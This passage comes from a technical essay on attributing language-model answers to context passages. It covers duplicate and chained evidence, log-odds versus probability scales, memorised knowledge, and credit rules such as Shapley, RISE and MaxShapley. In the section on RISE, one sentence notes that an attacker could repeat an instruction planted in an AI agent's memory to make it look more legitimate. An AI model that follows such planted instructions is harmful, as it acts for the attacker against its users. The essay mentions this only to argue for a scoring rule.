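But a language model can also answer from its own knowledge or by guessing. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how often models need each piece of marked evidence. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max the full context, and then the same context with one piece of evidence removed. For MuSiQue they removed a whole paragraph, and for HotpotQA and the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA they removed the marked sentences of one article. As a control, they instead removed background text of similar length. The table shows averages over the three models.

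| Benchmark | Questions | Correct with full context | Correct without one piece of evidence | Correct without background text | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2% | 69.7% | 81.5% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 88.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 17.0% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the full context. For each question, Tao and colleagues computed the share of removals that made the answer wrong, and averaged these shares over questions. On HotpotQA, the averages ranged from 15.6% to 17.2% across models.

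A HotpotQA question has two pieces of evidence, so this average limits how many questions can need both. A question that needs both contributes 100% to the average, and a question that needs just one contributes 50%. At most 16.6% of the correctly answered questions can therefore need both pieces, and at least two-thirds are still answered correctly whichever piece is removed. For MuSiQue, at most 27.4% can need every marked paragraph.

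An answer that survives the removal of either passage alone may still depend on the context. In the film example, suppose that B is the only passage that mentions a birthplace. A model could then guess the answer from B alone. If it has also memorized where the director was born, it could answer from A alone, because A gives the director's name. Either passage is then enough, so the two links of the marked chain behave like redundant passages. A model that has memorized the whole answer needs neither passage. Tao and colleagues removed one piece at a time, so their results can't show whether the model needed one of the passages or neither.

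There is evidence for each of these ways around the chain. *LastingBench* (2025) found that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored as high as 0.41 on HotpotQA without any context. Three smaller Qwen models scored 0.26 to 0.28 on HotpotQA but only 0.07 to 0.10 on MuSiQue, which fits the table, where MuSiQue shows a greater need for evidence. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) points out that a model can sometimes answer a "which person" question by picking the only person in a passage. The context may also contain the same fact elsewhere, as in the documents Yuan and colleagues studied.

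Some marked chains are also incomplete. According to *ConRAG*, 312 of the 2,066 MuSiQue questions have at least one link that no document supports. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) trained a classifier to detect whether the retrieved passages contain the fact needed at each hop. A system built on GPT-4.1-mini answered 68.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly when the classifier found every fact, and 52.9% when it judged one missing. The classifier makes mistakes, so some of the facts it judged missing were probably present.

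Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the MuSiQue questions to block these routes. They replaced the people and works with invented ones, split some facts into two statements, and added complete chains that lead to wrong answers. The share of correct answers lost when evidence was removed rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while removing background text left about 90% or more of the correct answers intact. In a separate test on 73 questions, the share lost was 23.3% for the originals, 57.9% with invented names and rewritten facts, and 91.3% when false chains were also added. Recall and guessing therefore both seem to matter, although the 57.9% figure combines two changes. Besides preventing guessing, the false chains may also raise the losses by giving the model a specific wrong answer to choose once the real evidence is gone.

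A model's citations do not reliably identify the passages it needed. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) examined MuSiQue questions that ten models had answered correctly. Even the best model cited only 76% of the marked passages, and the models most often left out the earlier hops. Given the removal tests, the models may not have needed some of the passages they left out.

The removal results probably understate how often both passages affect the value function. On HotpotQA, Tao and colleagues removed only the marked sentences, so the model could still get the answer from the rest of the article. They also checked only whether the answer stayed correct, so they missed any drop in log-odds that left the answer unchanged.

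## Is the interaction in the model or in the scale of measurement?

In the previous two sections, the value functions for copies and chains took only two values, 0 and L. Real answers have intermediate probabilities, so it matters whether we measure the probability, its logarithm or its log-odds. The same two passages can be additive on one of these scales, redundant on another and jointly necessary on the third.

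### Two pairs of passages with additive evidence

Suppose the answer is a single token, and each passage adds a fixed amount to its log-odds whatever else is in the context. In a strong pair, the log-odds are −4 with neither passage, and each passage adds 6. In a weak pair, the log-odds are −8 with neither passage, and each passage adds 4.

| Pair | Unit | Neither | One | Both | Interaction | R² of linear surrogate |
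|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | log-odds | −4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | probability | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.9997 | −0.74 | 0.78 |
| Strong | log-probability | −4.02 | −0.13 | −0.0003 | −3.76 | 0.69 |
| Weak | log-odds | −8 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak | probability | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.5 | +0.46 | 0.70 |
| Weak | log-probability | −8.00 | −4.02 | −0.69 | −0.66 | 0.996 |

On the probability scale, the strong pair looks redundant because either passage alone raises the probability to 0.881, which leaves little for the other to add. The weak pair looks jointly necessary because one passage alone raises the probability to only 0.018, while both together raise it to 0.5.

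These interactions come from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities, which is steep around a probability of 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1. On the probability scale, two equally strong passages therefore appear redundant if one alone makes the answer more likely than not, and jointly necessary if one alone leaves it less likely than not.

Log-probability is almost the same as log-odds for unlikely answers and flattens only as the probability approaches 1. Two helpful passages whose effects add in log-odds therefore always have a negative interaction in log-probability. For the weak pair, this interaction is only 9% of the total rise, but it has the opposite sign to the interaction in probability.

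Correctness is an even coarser unit. If the model gives the answer whenever the answer's probability is above one half, the strong pair becomes an exact OR relation. The masking experiments in Yuan et al. and Tao et al. measured correctness, so they can't distinguish duplicates from independent passages that are each strong enough to produce the answer alone.

A mismatch of units can also look like an interaction. For a passage in the strong pair, ContextCite's weight would be 6, in log-odds. Liu and colleagues compute leave-one-out scores in log-probability and would get 0.13 for the same passage. A large gap between the two scores is a sign of interaction only if both are in the same unit.

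### Which interactions can a change of scale remove?

Medical statisticians have long had several definitions of interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives three for a pair of treatments, where p₁₁ is the response rate with both, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with one, and p₀₀ is the rate with neither. The first, additive definition is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. The second, multiplicative definition is the ratio p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁), and the third is the same ratio with odds in place of rates. The logarithms of these two ratios are the log-probability and log-odds interactions in the table.

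*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect the outcome, they must interact under at least one of the first two definitions. If there were neither an additive nor a multiplicative interaction, p₁₁ and p₀₀ would have the same sum and the same product as p₁₀ and p₀₁. A sum and a product determine a pair of numbers, so the two pairs would be identical and one of the factors would have no effect. Any two passages that both matter therefore interact in probability, in log-probability or in both, and a claim about whether they interact has to specify the scale.

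Some interactions remain under every change of scale that preserves the order of the values. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* identifies these as interactions in which the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. If each factor always pushes the outcome the same way, some rescaling removes the interaction, according to the first paper.

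Text can behave like this too. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), whose *SPEX* method adds interaction terms to the surrogate, use the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. "Never" makes the review more positive when "fails" is present, but probably more negative when "fails" is missing.

The interaction between exact duplicates also survives a change of scale, for a different reason. The value with both copies equals the value with one, and equal values stay equal on any scale. The second copy therefore has no effect when the first is present, but it has an effect when the first is absent. No additive formula can reproduce that. The same argument applies to two passages that are useful only together.

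But if the second copy changes the value even slightly, some rescaling makes the pair additive. Distinguishing a near-duplicate from strong independent evidence then depends on small differences near the ceiling and on a scale chosen in advance. ContextCite uses log-odds for every answer, so the scale is not chosen separately for each pair.

### What log-odds repair

Researchers justify using log-odds mostly by its advantages for regression. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that probabilities are bounded, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry argue that the log-odds transformation is more natural for measuring linear correlation. Bayes' rule provides another reason, based on how evidence combines. When two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, each multiplies the odds by its own factor, and so adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever the starting odds. A model that weighed passages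 this way would be additive in log-odds.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows how the choice of scale affects Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, for a model that is linear in log-odds. When the output is measured in log-odds, an input's share depends only on its own value. When the output is measured in probability, the share also depends on the values and variances of the other inputs.

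Using log-odds does not remove the interaction between duplicate passages, because a duplicate is not independent evidence. If the second passage of the strong pair repeated the first, the log-odds would be −4 with neither passage, 2 with either one and 2 with both. The interaction would then be −6, as large in magnitude as the effect of the fact.

Log-odds also magnify differences that few users would notice. A passage that raises the probability from 0.999 to 0.99999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, as much as one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.99. In log-probability, the first change is only 0.001. Both units magnify changes near zero, where a rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 adds 4.6 in either. Because the regression minimises squared errors in these units, a few masks with extreme probabilities can strongly influence all the weights.

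### Answers with many tokens

The probability of a whole statement is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. If the model gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 0.9, the statement has a probability of 0.042, log-odds of −3.12 and a log-probability of −3.16. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite uses the log-odds of the whole statement, so for long answers it in effect works with log-probabilities and loses the correction that log-odds provide near a probability of 1.

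Suppose only one of the 30 tokens, such as the name of a town, depends on the context, and its log-odds follow the strong pair, while the other 29 tokens stay at a probability of 0.9. The log-odds of the statement are then −7.07 with neither passage, −3.14 with one and −3.01 with both. The interaction is −3.80 and the linear surrogate has an R² of only 0.70, although the evidence is additive for the town token. ContextCite can attribute any span of an answer, and attributing just the town would remove this interaction.

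Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity of the original answer, which is its average log-probability per token. For a given answer, this divides the log-probability by a constant, the number of tokens, so it changes the size of the interactions but not their share of the total effect or R². *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) also uses an average log-likelihood to measure the effect of removing segments. Averaging makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the measure still has a ceiling of 0 because no token's log-probability can exceed 0.

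*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SPEX that needs less computation, calls the value function "problem dependent" and names perplexity as its choice for question answering. If that means perplexity itself and not its logarithm, the unit greatly affects which interaction appears. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability. In the weak pair, it falls from 2,982 with neither passage to 56 with one and 2 with both. Nearly all of the improvement comes with the first passage, so two passages that look jointly necessary in probability would look almost like exact duplicates in perplexity.

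Units can also differ within a single paper. Kang and colleagues use a log-odds-like score of the positive class for film reviews, log-perplexity for HotpotQA, and the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" for a true-or-false puzzle. LIME, their linear baseline, had an average R² of 0.59 to 0.83 across review lengths and 0.38 to 0.53 on HotpotQA. The model and the task also differed, so the unit is only one possible reason for the gap.

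### The floor and the ceiling

The value function is saturated when adding or removing evidence hardly changes it. A chain of facts causes saturation at the low end of the function's range, because once one link is missing, the answer is already unlikely and removing the other links makes little further difference.

How little one passage appears to do alone depends on the unit of measurement. In the film example without the copy, A names the director and B gives that person's birthplace. Suppose the log-odds of the right town are −9 with neither passage or with A alone, −4 with B alone and 3 with both. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.0001, 0.018 and 0.953. In probability, the interaction makes up 98% of the total rise, and B looks useless without A. In log-odds, the interaction makes up 7 of the 12 units, or 58%, because B alone raises the odds of the right town about 150-fold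 by mentioning it. Both descriptions are accurate, since B alone makes the right town much more likely but still improbable.

At the ceiling, the context contains more evidence than the model needs. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B is given the Wikipedia article on the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin and correctly names his party, the Liberal Party of Australia. The two highest ContextCite scores are 0.039 and 0.013, far below those in the Antarctic example.

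The scores may be near zero because the model learned Askin's party in training, or because the article indicates it so often that random masks almost never remove every mention. One run without the article would help distinguish these explanations, because the answer would stay likely only if the model already knew it or could guess it from the question.

### Knowledge in the weights as a hidden copy

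A fact the model remembers acts like one more copy in the context, except that no mask removes it. If memory alone is enough for the answer, the value function is the same for every mask. Every weight and interaction is then zero, in any unit and with any number of ablations, so interaction terms can't reveal the remembered copy.

The effects of memory and context could instead add up. If they added in log-odds, a passage would keep its weight however well the model knew the fact. Trinh and colleagues reported an experiment in July 2026 that offers some evidence on this. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held out a second. Their benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three relevant passages from each collection. GPT-4o helped select the passages and smoothed the six into one continuous text. The researchers then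 compared the scores of four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning.

The scores of ContextCite and two other methods that rely on the answer's probability shifted lower. Since ContextCite works in log-odds, this shift fits a hidden copy better than additive evidence. The scores of TokenShapley, which reads the model's internal states, changed only slightly.

The rankings changed too. On an agreement measure that weights the top ranks most and has a maximum of 1, the rankings before and after fine-tuning scored between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the method and model. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so in the worst cases the agreement was barely above chance. The new knowledge may not explain all of this change, because ContextCite's rankings vary with the random masks and fine-tuning can change a model in other ways.

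Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to identify which passages the model had trained on. If a relevant passage had little effect, they inferred that the model already knew its content. The best method labelled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

This result is unsurprising given the hidden copy. The test included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any context and the original model did not. The fine-tuned model can answer these from memory, so it needs none of the six passages, not even the three it had never seen. Low scores are therefore correct for both seen and unseen passages and cannot distinguish them.

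The usual quality checks do not reveal the problem. On TyDi QA, HotpotQA and a news summarisation set, ContextCite's LDS was between 0.77 and 0.97 across the three models. On the cybersecurity questions, the top-ranked passage for the original Qwen3-32B restored 57% of the accuracy that the full context adds, but removing it eliminated only 7%. The figures come from different datasets, so they do not contradict each other. LDS is based on removals, and their effects change when the context or the model's memory contains a substitute for the removed passage.

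In a study published in November 2026, Abbas and colleagues compared claims that come from context with claims that come from memory. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, often a date, replaced it throughout the passages and their titles with a false one, and asked the question again. They labelled the claim as coming from the context if the model now gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. On a set of factual questions, memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could label, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 35 of 426, or 8.2%.

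On these claims, ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.507, against 0.541 for leave-one-out scores. With only 35 claims from memory, the interval for ContextCite runs from 0.413 to 0.605, so a weak signal remains possible. Abbas and colleagues suspect the results are weak partly because of redundancy and partly because removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate value at once instead of forcing a choice between them.

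The better signals came from runs without any context. The model's uncertainty about the disputed token had an AUROC of 0.778 when the prompt contained no passages and 0.501 when it did. Saturation would produce this difference, because once a passage supplies the value, the model's confidence is high whether or not it could have produced the value without the passage.

Even the better signal shows whether the model can produce a value from memory, not whether it used memory to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without context for 220 claims, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them. The labels are also limited because they record only which source the answer follows when memory and the passage disagree. Moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave a memory rate of 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model that does not follow an implausible date may still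 have relied on the passage when the passage gave the correct date.

### Which scale should one use?

One view is that the right scale is the one on which a simple surrogate fits best. If passages are additive in log-odds, one weight per passage describes their effects completely, and that weight stays valid whichever other passages are present. *RepoShapley* (2026), which selects code snippets for a code-completion model, gives some practical support for a graded scale. It found that average log-likelihood worked better than exact match or the similarity between the generated and the correct code. Exact match gives no credit to a snippet that brings the model closer to the right completion without reaching it, and both measures depend on the generated text, which a small change in the context can alter completely.

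A good fit can still mislead, because R² is the share of variation explained, and the variation differs between units. In log-odds, much of it may lie between probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.001, where the model would almost never give the answer. LDS doesn't help in choosing among the three units, because it is the same in all of them.

On the other view, the right scale depends on the decision the scores are meant to inform. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* repeats an old argument from epidemiology that interactions between risk factors are more meaningful as differences in risk than as ratios, because differences show how many cases an intervention would prevent. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt similarly needs to know how far the probability would fall. In the strong pair, dropping one passage lowers it by 12 percentage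 points and dropping both lowers it by 98. For this user the passages are largely interchangeable, which two equal weights of 6 do not show.

Probability isn't always what the user needs either. Over a million answers, a probability of 0.999 means about 1,000 departures from the expected answer, while 0.99999 means about 10. Trinh and colleagues prefer correctness because, they argue, likelihood measures only the model's confidence in particular tokens. But correctness turns graded evidence into exact OR and AND relations, so it is a poor measure for deciding whether passages truly duplicate each other.

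The surrogate can be fitted in one unit and read in another. For the strong pair, the formula −4 + 6v₁ + 6v₂ predicts the log-odds, and converting its predictions gives the correct probabilities of 0.018, 0.881 and 0.9997. The apparent redundancy in probability then needs no interaction term. However, a single weight no longer gives the effect of a removal on the probability. To find that effect, one has to specify the rest of the context and compare two converted predictions. Exact copies and links that are useless alone still need interaction terms, because no conversion makes them additive.

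## Who deserves the credit when either passage would have been enough?

A surrogate with enough interaction terms can reproduce the value of every mask, but this doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Even with all eight values for the film example, where the model needs (A or A′) and B, we still have to decide how much of the answer to attribute to A, and that depends on what the score is for.

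### Three questions about a repeated fact

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that a single score tends to blur:

- Region necessity: would the answer be different without this one region?
- Fact dependence: would it be different if the document no longer stated the fact anywhere?
- Source attribution: from which copy did the model take the fact?

In the film example, the answer depends on the director's name, but it does not need A. This does not mean that the document did not matter, or that a citation of A is wrong.

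Masking can answer the first two questions but not the third. One model might take the director's name from the first passage that gives it, and another from the last. With the full context, one uses A and the other uses A′. Yet both answer correctly under exactly the same masks, because each switches to the other copy when the copy it would normally use is missing. Masking a redundant passage therefore shows what the model does without that passage, which may differ from what it does when the passage is present.

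Graded values don't solve this. Even if A alone gives higher log-odds than A′ alone, the model may have used A′ when it had both.

Benchmarks that score citations also have to decide how to credit copies. MMDocRAG compares the quotes a system cites with the annotated ones, so a system that cites one of two equivalent quotes loses credit for the other. Yuan and colleagues re-scored 91 published systems on 200 questions and counted a missed quote as found if the cited copies covered its facts. This reversed 11.4% of the pairwise orderings among the 65 stronger systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th place, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th. The original metric favoured systems that cite many quotes. The new one measures whether the cited evidence is sufficient, but not whether the model needed it or read it.

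### Three ways to divide the same effect

Suppose the value is 1 when a mask keeps B and at least one of A and A′, and 0 otherwise. The total effect of the context is then 1, and three common rules divide it differently among the three passages.

Under leave-one-out, A and A′ each score 0 because removing either one from the full context leaves the value at 1. B scores 1 because removing it lowers the value to 0.

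A passage's **Shapley value** is the average amount it raises the value when passages are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. A raises the value only if B is already there and A′ is not, which happens in one of the six orders (B, A, A′). The same holds for A′, so each gets 1/6. B raises the value unless it comes first, so it gets 4/6, or 2/3.

**Regression on uniform masks** again gives each passage a weight equal to the average value with the passage minus the average without it. With A, the value is 1 whenever the mask keeps B, so the average is 1/2. Without A, the value is 1 only when the mask keeps both A′ and B, so the average is 1/4. A therefore gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and so does A′ by symmetry. The average is 3/4 with B and 0 without it, so B gets 3/4.

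If we treat the scores as predictions, the drop from removing several passages should be the sum of their scores.

| Removed from the full context | Actual drop | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or A′ alone | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| A and A′ | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B and one of the copies | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/4 |

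Leave-one-out correctly predicts every removal except removing only the two copies, where it misses the whole effect. Shapley is right only about removing all three passages, and regression only about removing B together with one copy. Regression still has the smallest mean squared error over the eight masks, at 1/16, compared with 1/12 for Shapley and 1/8 for leave-one-out, if each formula's constant is set so that it predicts the full context correctly. No three scores can predict every removal, because A and A′ would each need a score of 0, but their scores would need to sum to 1.

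Leave-one-out still suits questions about this exact prompt, and regression suits questions about the many sets of passages a search engine might return. Shapley values suit dividing a fixed sum, because they always add up to the total effect.

None of the three measures how important the director's name is as a fact. With m copies of the name, each copy has a Shapley value of 1/(m(m + 1)) and B has m/(m + 1). With one copy, the name and B get 1/2 each. With five, the copies together get 1/6 and B gets 5/6, although the answer depends on the name as much as before. Scoring the fact requires treating all its copies as a single unit, and therefore knowing where they are.

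### Credit only for what nothing else supplies

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that a passage should get credit only for information that the rest of the context does not contain. Their method is called RISE, for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. Its basic quantity is

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units)

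where Cᵢ is a unit of the prompt, such as a retrieved passage or an instruction, and T is the model's distribution over the next token. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning Cᵢ reduces the uncertainty about T for someone who already knows the other units. The RISE score is Δᵢ divided by the sum of these quantities over all units, so the scores add up to 1.

RISE gives no credit for repetition, and there is a good argument for this rule. If a score grows with repetition, five copies of one press release can look like five sources that agree. An attacker who plants an instruction in an AI agent's memory could also make it seem more legitimate by repeating it.

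Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone asking the way to a café. Adviser A says to walk two blocks and turn left, B repeats this, and C recommends the second right. The person turns left. According to the paper, an explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing, because B adds no information.

But the formula does not give this result, because A also adds no information to B and so scores zero too. The paper proves in a corollary that two exact duplicates both get zero. In the film example, A and A′ would each get 0 and B would get all the credit, as with leave-one-out.

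Crediting A alone requires an order. The chain rule for mutual information splits the joint contribution of the two advisers into what the first provides and what the second adds:

I(A, B; T | C) = I(A; T | C) + I(B; T | C, A)

The second term is zero because B repeats A. If B comes first in the formula, B gets all the credit and A gets none. The café example implicitly uses the order in which the advisers spoke. That convention may be reasonable for deciding who deserves credit for the information, but it doesn't show which adviser the listener relied on, and RISE does not include it.

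The corollary also conflicts with another result in the paper, that adding a redundant unit leaves the original units' scores unchanged, because adding an exact copy of A changes A's score from positive to zero.

The zeros also depend on how the context varies. Mutual information is computed over a distribution of contexts, and the corollary assumes that the two copies always occur together. Suppose instead that a separate coin toss decides whether to keep each passage in the film example. If we already know which of the other two passages are present, learning whether A is present tells us more about the outcome only when B is present and A′ is missing. This happens a quarter of the time, so A contributes 1/4 of a bit. A′ also contributes 1/4, and B contributes 3/4. These values equal the regression weights, and dividing them by their sum gives RISE scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

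The experiments provide little evidence that RISE is better than simpler methods. Sengupta and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with questions from the SQuAD reading benchmark. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of the prompt, and compared explanations only where the model's output stayed the same. One metric, Dup-Split, measures how much credit is spread across copies, and lower scores are better.

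| Method | Dup-Split | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Removing parts of the prompt | 0.73 | 0.81 |

RISE splits credit less than removal does, but attention weights outperform RISE on both measures. Sengupta and colleagues argue that a method that deliberately moves credit away from copies is expected to be less stable. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which lists a Dup-Split of only 0.06 to 0.10 and a stability of 0.69 to 0.74 for RISE.

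In a second test, on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out gave identical results to every reported digit. Both split little credit across the overlapping passages (0.014, compared with 0.845 for attention). With both methods, removing the top-ranked units hurt the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. These results support scoring by removal over scoring by attention weights, but give no reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out.

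### Letting sources compete for each point

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) starts from the problem that search engines send fewer visitors to the sites they draw on when they answer questions directly. One remedy would be to pay those sites according to their contribution, but a rule that gives zero credit to both copies of a passage would let anyone wipe out a publisher's income by copying its pages.

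They choose the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total value.
- Two sources that contribute equally to every selection of the others get equal scores.
- A source that never adds anything gets zero.
- If the total value is the sum of two parts, each source's score is the sum of its scores for the parts.

The second condition rules out crediting only the first of two identical sources. Together, the two conditions give each source half the credit when either one is sufficient and nothing else matters.

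Computing exact Shapley values normally requires a value for every subset of sources. MaxShapley avoids this by choosing a simpler value function. A language model divides the finished answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The value of a set I of sources is then

U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max vᵢⱼ, with the maximum taken over the sources i in I

where vᵢⱼ is the support that source i gives to point j, and wⱼ is the weight of the point. In the experiments, all points have equal weight. Each point counts only at the level of its best source, so a second source that supports it equally well adds nothing.

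For example, the answer to the HotpotQA question about Corliss Archer has two key points: Shirley Temple played the role, and she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. If two documents fully support the first point and a third fully supports the second, the first two get 1/4 of the credit each and the third gets 1/2. If one of the first two had a support of only 0.7, they would share the credit equally up to 0.7, and the other would get the remaining 0.3 alone. Their shares of that point would be 0.35 and 0.65, or 0.175 and 0.325 of the whole answer.

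The film example has the same structure, so MaxShapley would give 1/4 each to A and A′ and 1/2 to B. The Shapley values of the actual effect on the answer were 1/6 each for A and A′ and 2/3 for B. They differ because MaxShapley adds up the values of the key points, so B is worth 1/2 even without a passage that names the director. The formula handles redundancy within a point but treats different points as independent, even when the answer needs all of them.

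Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO, each with six sources that two people had labelled as relevant or irrelevant. They compared the top-ranked sources with the relevant ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources in both sets by the number in either. On MuSiQue with GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 and used 5.4% of the tokens needed for exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP, an approximation that fits a weighted linear surrogate to sampled subsets, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach similar quality.

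The exact Shapley values in this comparison came from generating a new answer for every subset of sources and having a language model grade it. MaxShapley's rankings agreed strongly with these on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and moderately on MS MARCO. But agreement in rank is weak evidence that the amounts of credit match. In the film example, the two divisions of credit rank the passages identically, but B's share differs by a sixth of the total, which matters if the scores determine payments.

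The graded answers are not a perfect reference either. In one case, two answers with the same meaning consistently scored 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. Patel and colleagues use this to argue for rating sources against individual points. But the division into points also affects the results. On a 30-question sample from MuSiQue, skipping the step that filters repetitive points raised the average Jaccard index from 0.76 to 0.89, but it lowered the index slightly on the other two datasets.

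MaxShapley measures how well the sources support an answer, not how the model used them. It uses only the question, the answer and the sources, and does not test what the model would have written without a source. In the Antarctic example, a fair rater would rate the misread McMurdo sentence as weak support for the false January figure, so MaxShapley could miss the cause of the mistake, which ContextCite found. MaxShapley would also credit a passage that states a fact the model had already learned in training, even if the passage had no effect on the answer.

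Support may be the better basis for payment, because a publisher's income then does not depend on what the model memorised in training. With equal shares, however, a publisher can earn more by submitting duplicates. If two publishers each fully support a point, each gets half, but if one submits its page twice, it gets two thirds.

Patel and colleagues also describe a version that rewards confirmation. If t sources each fully support a point, its value becomes 1 + λ(t − 1), divided equally among them, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, two sources get 0.75 each, instead of 0.5 under the original rule. Patel and colleagues warn that this makes sense only for independent sources and could mislead when passages are copies or light rewrites of each other.

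### When two causes are each sufficient

Lawyers and philosophers have a similar problem with the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The leave-one-out score applies this test to passages. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Alice comes home tanned after visiting both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. The salon fails the test because the Roman sun would have tanned her anyway.

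The standard solution is to test each cause with the other absent. If Alice had not been in Rome, the salon would have made the difference, so it counts as a cause. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) treats a forest fire started by two matches the same way, by supposing that the second match was never lit. In the film example, A passes this test when A′ is removed from the context, and A′ passes when A is removed. B passes the ordinary test, so all three passages are causes.

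This is better than calling the director's name irrelevant, but it doesn't distinguish redundant passages from jointly necessary ones, because each passage counts as a cause in both cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restores the distinction by requiring that any other variables held fixed keep their actual values. If lightning and a dropped match could each have burned down the forest, only the two together are a cause. If the fire needed both, each is a cause by itself.

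*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) follows Halpern in giving each cause a degree of responsibility. The lightning and the match get 1/2 each when either was enough, and 1 each when both were needed. By the same rule, A and A′ would get 1/2 each, and B would get 1. A score of 1/2 means that the passage has to be removed together with one other before the answer fails. These scores distinguish redundant passages from jointly necessary ones, which regression weights cannot do for a single pair. The scores for A, A′ and B add up to 2, so they are not shares of the total.

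Asking which copy the model read is like asking who broke the bottle in another standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people say that Suzy's throw was the cause. Her throw counts as a cause if we hold Billy's absent, but the same test with the roles swapped makes Billy's throw a cause too. Halpern points out that a description that records only who threw and whether the bottle shattered can't distinguish the two, so he adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. No such test makes Billy's throw a cause.

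Masks and answers alone leave out the intermediate variables needed to assign credit between the passages, and those variables would have to come from inside the language model. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) shows how to locate where a model reads a fact that appears once. Two small Qwen models received a prompt like "My dog's name is Pepper" and had to give the name. The test replaced the model's internal activity at one position in the text and measured how far this switched its preference between Pepper and another name, Rocky. Replacing the activity at the name switched the preference fully until the late layers, while replacing it at the question's mention of the dog did not switch it.

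On one of the models, the researchers also blocked the answer's attention to the name, which removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. With two copies, blocking attention to one could fail, just as masking it could, because the model could use the other. Halpern's approach suggests removing A while holding the information that flows from A′ at its actual level. If the model had been using only A, it should then fail to give the answer.

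Another option is to change a passage instead of removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a case in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. Only a different order from the major would have changed what they did. Similarly, one could put a false name in A, leave A′ as it is, and see which name the answer gives. But the two passages would then conflict, which they did not in the original context. Schuster and colleagues found that models choose between conflicting passages partly by their source, so the passage the model follows in this test may not be the one it used when the two agreed.

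A model may also draw on both copies at once, in which case there is no single source. The philosopher David Lewis thought such symmetrical cases were poor tests for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them.

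## How can combinations of passages be written into the surrogate?

A linear surrogate has one weight each for A, A′ and B, so it cannot represent that A and A′ are substitutes. We can fix this by adding terms for sets of passages. The two standard ways to write these terms are the Möbius expansion and the Fourier expansion.

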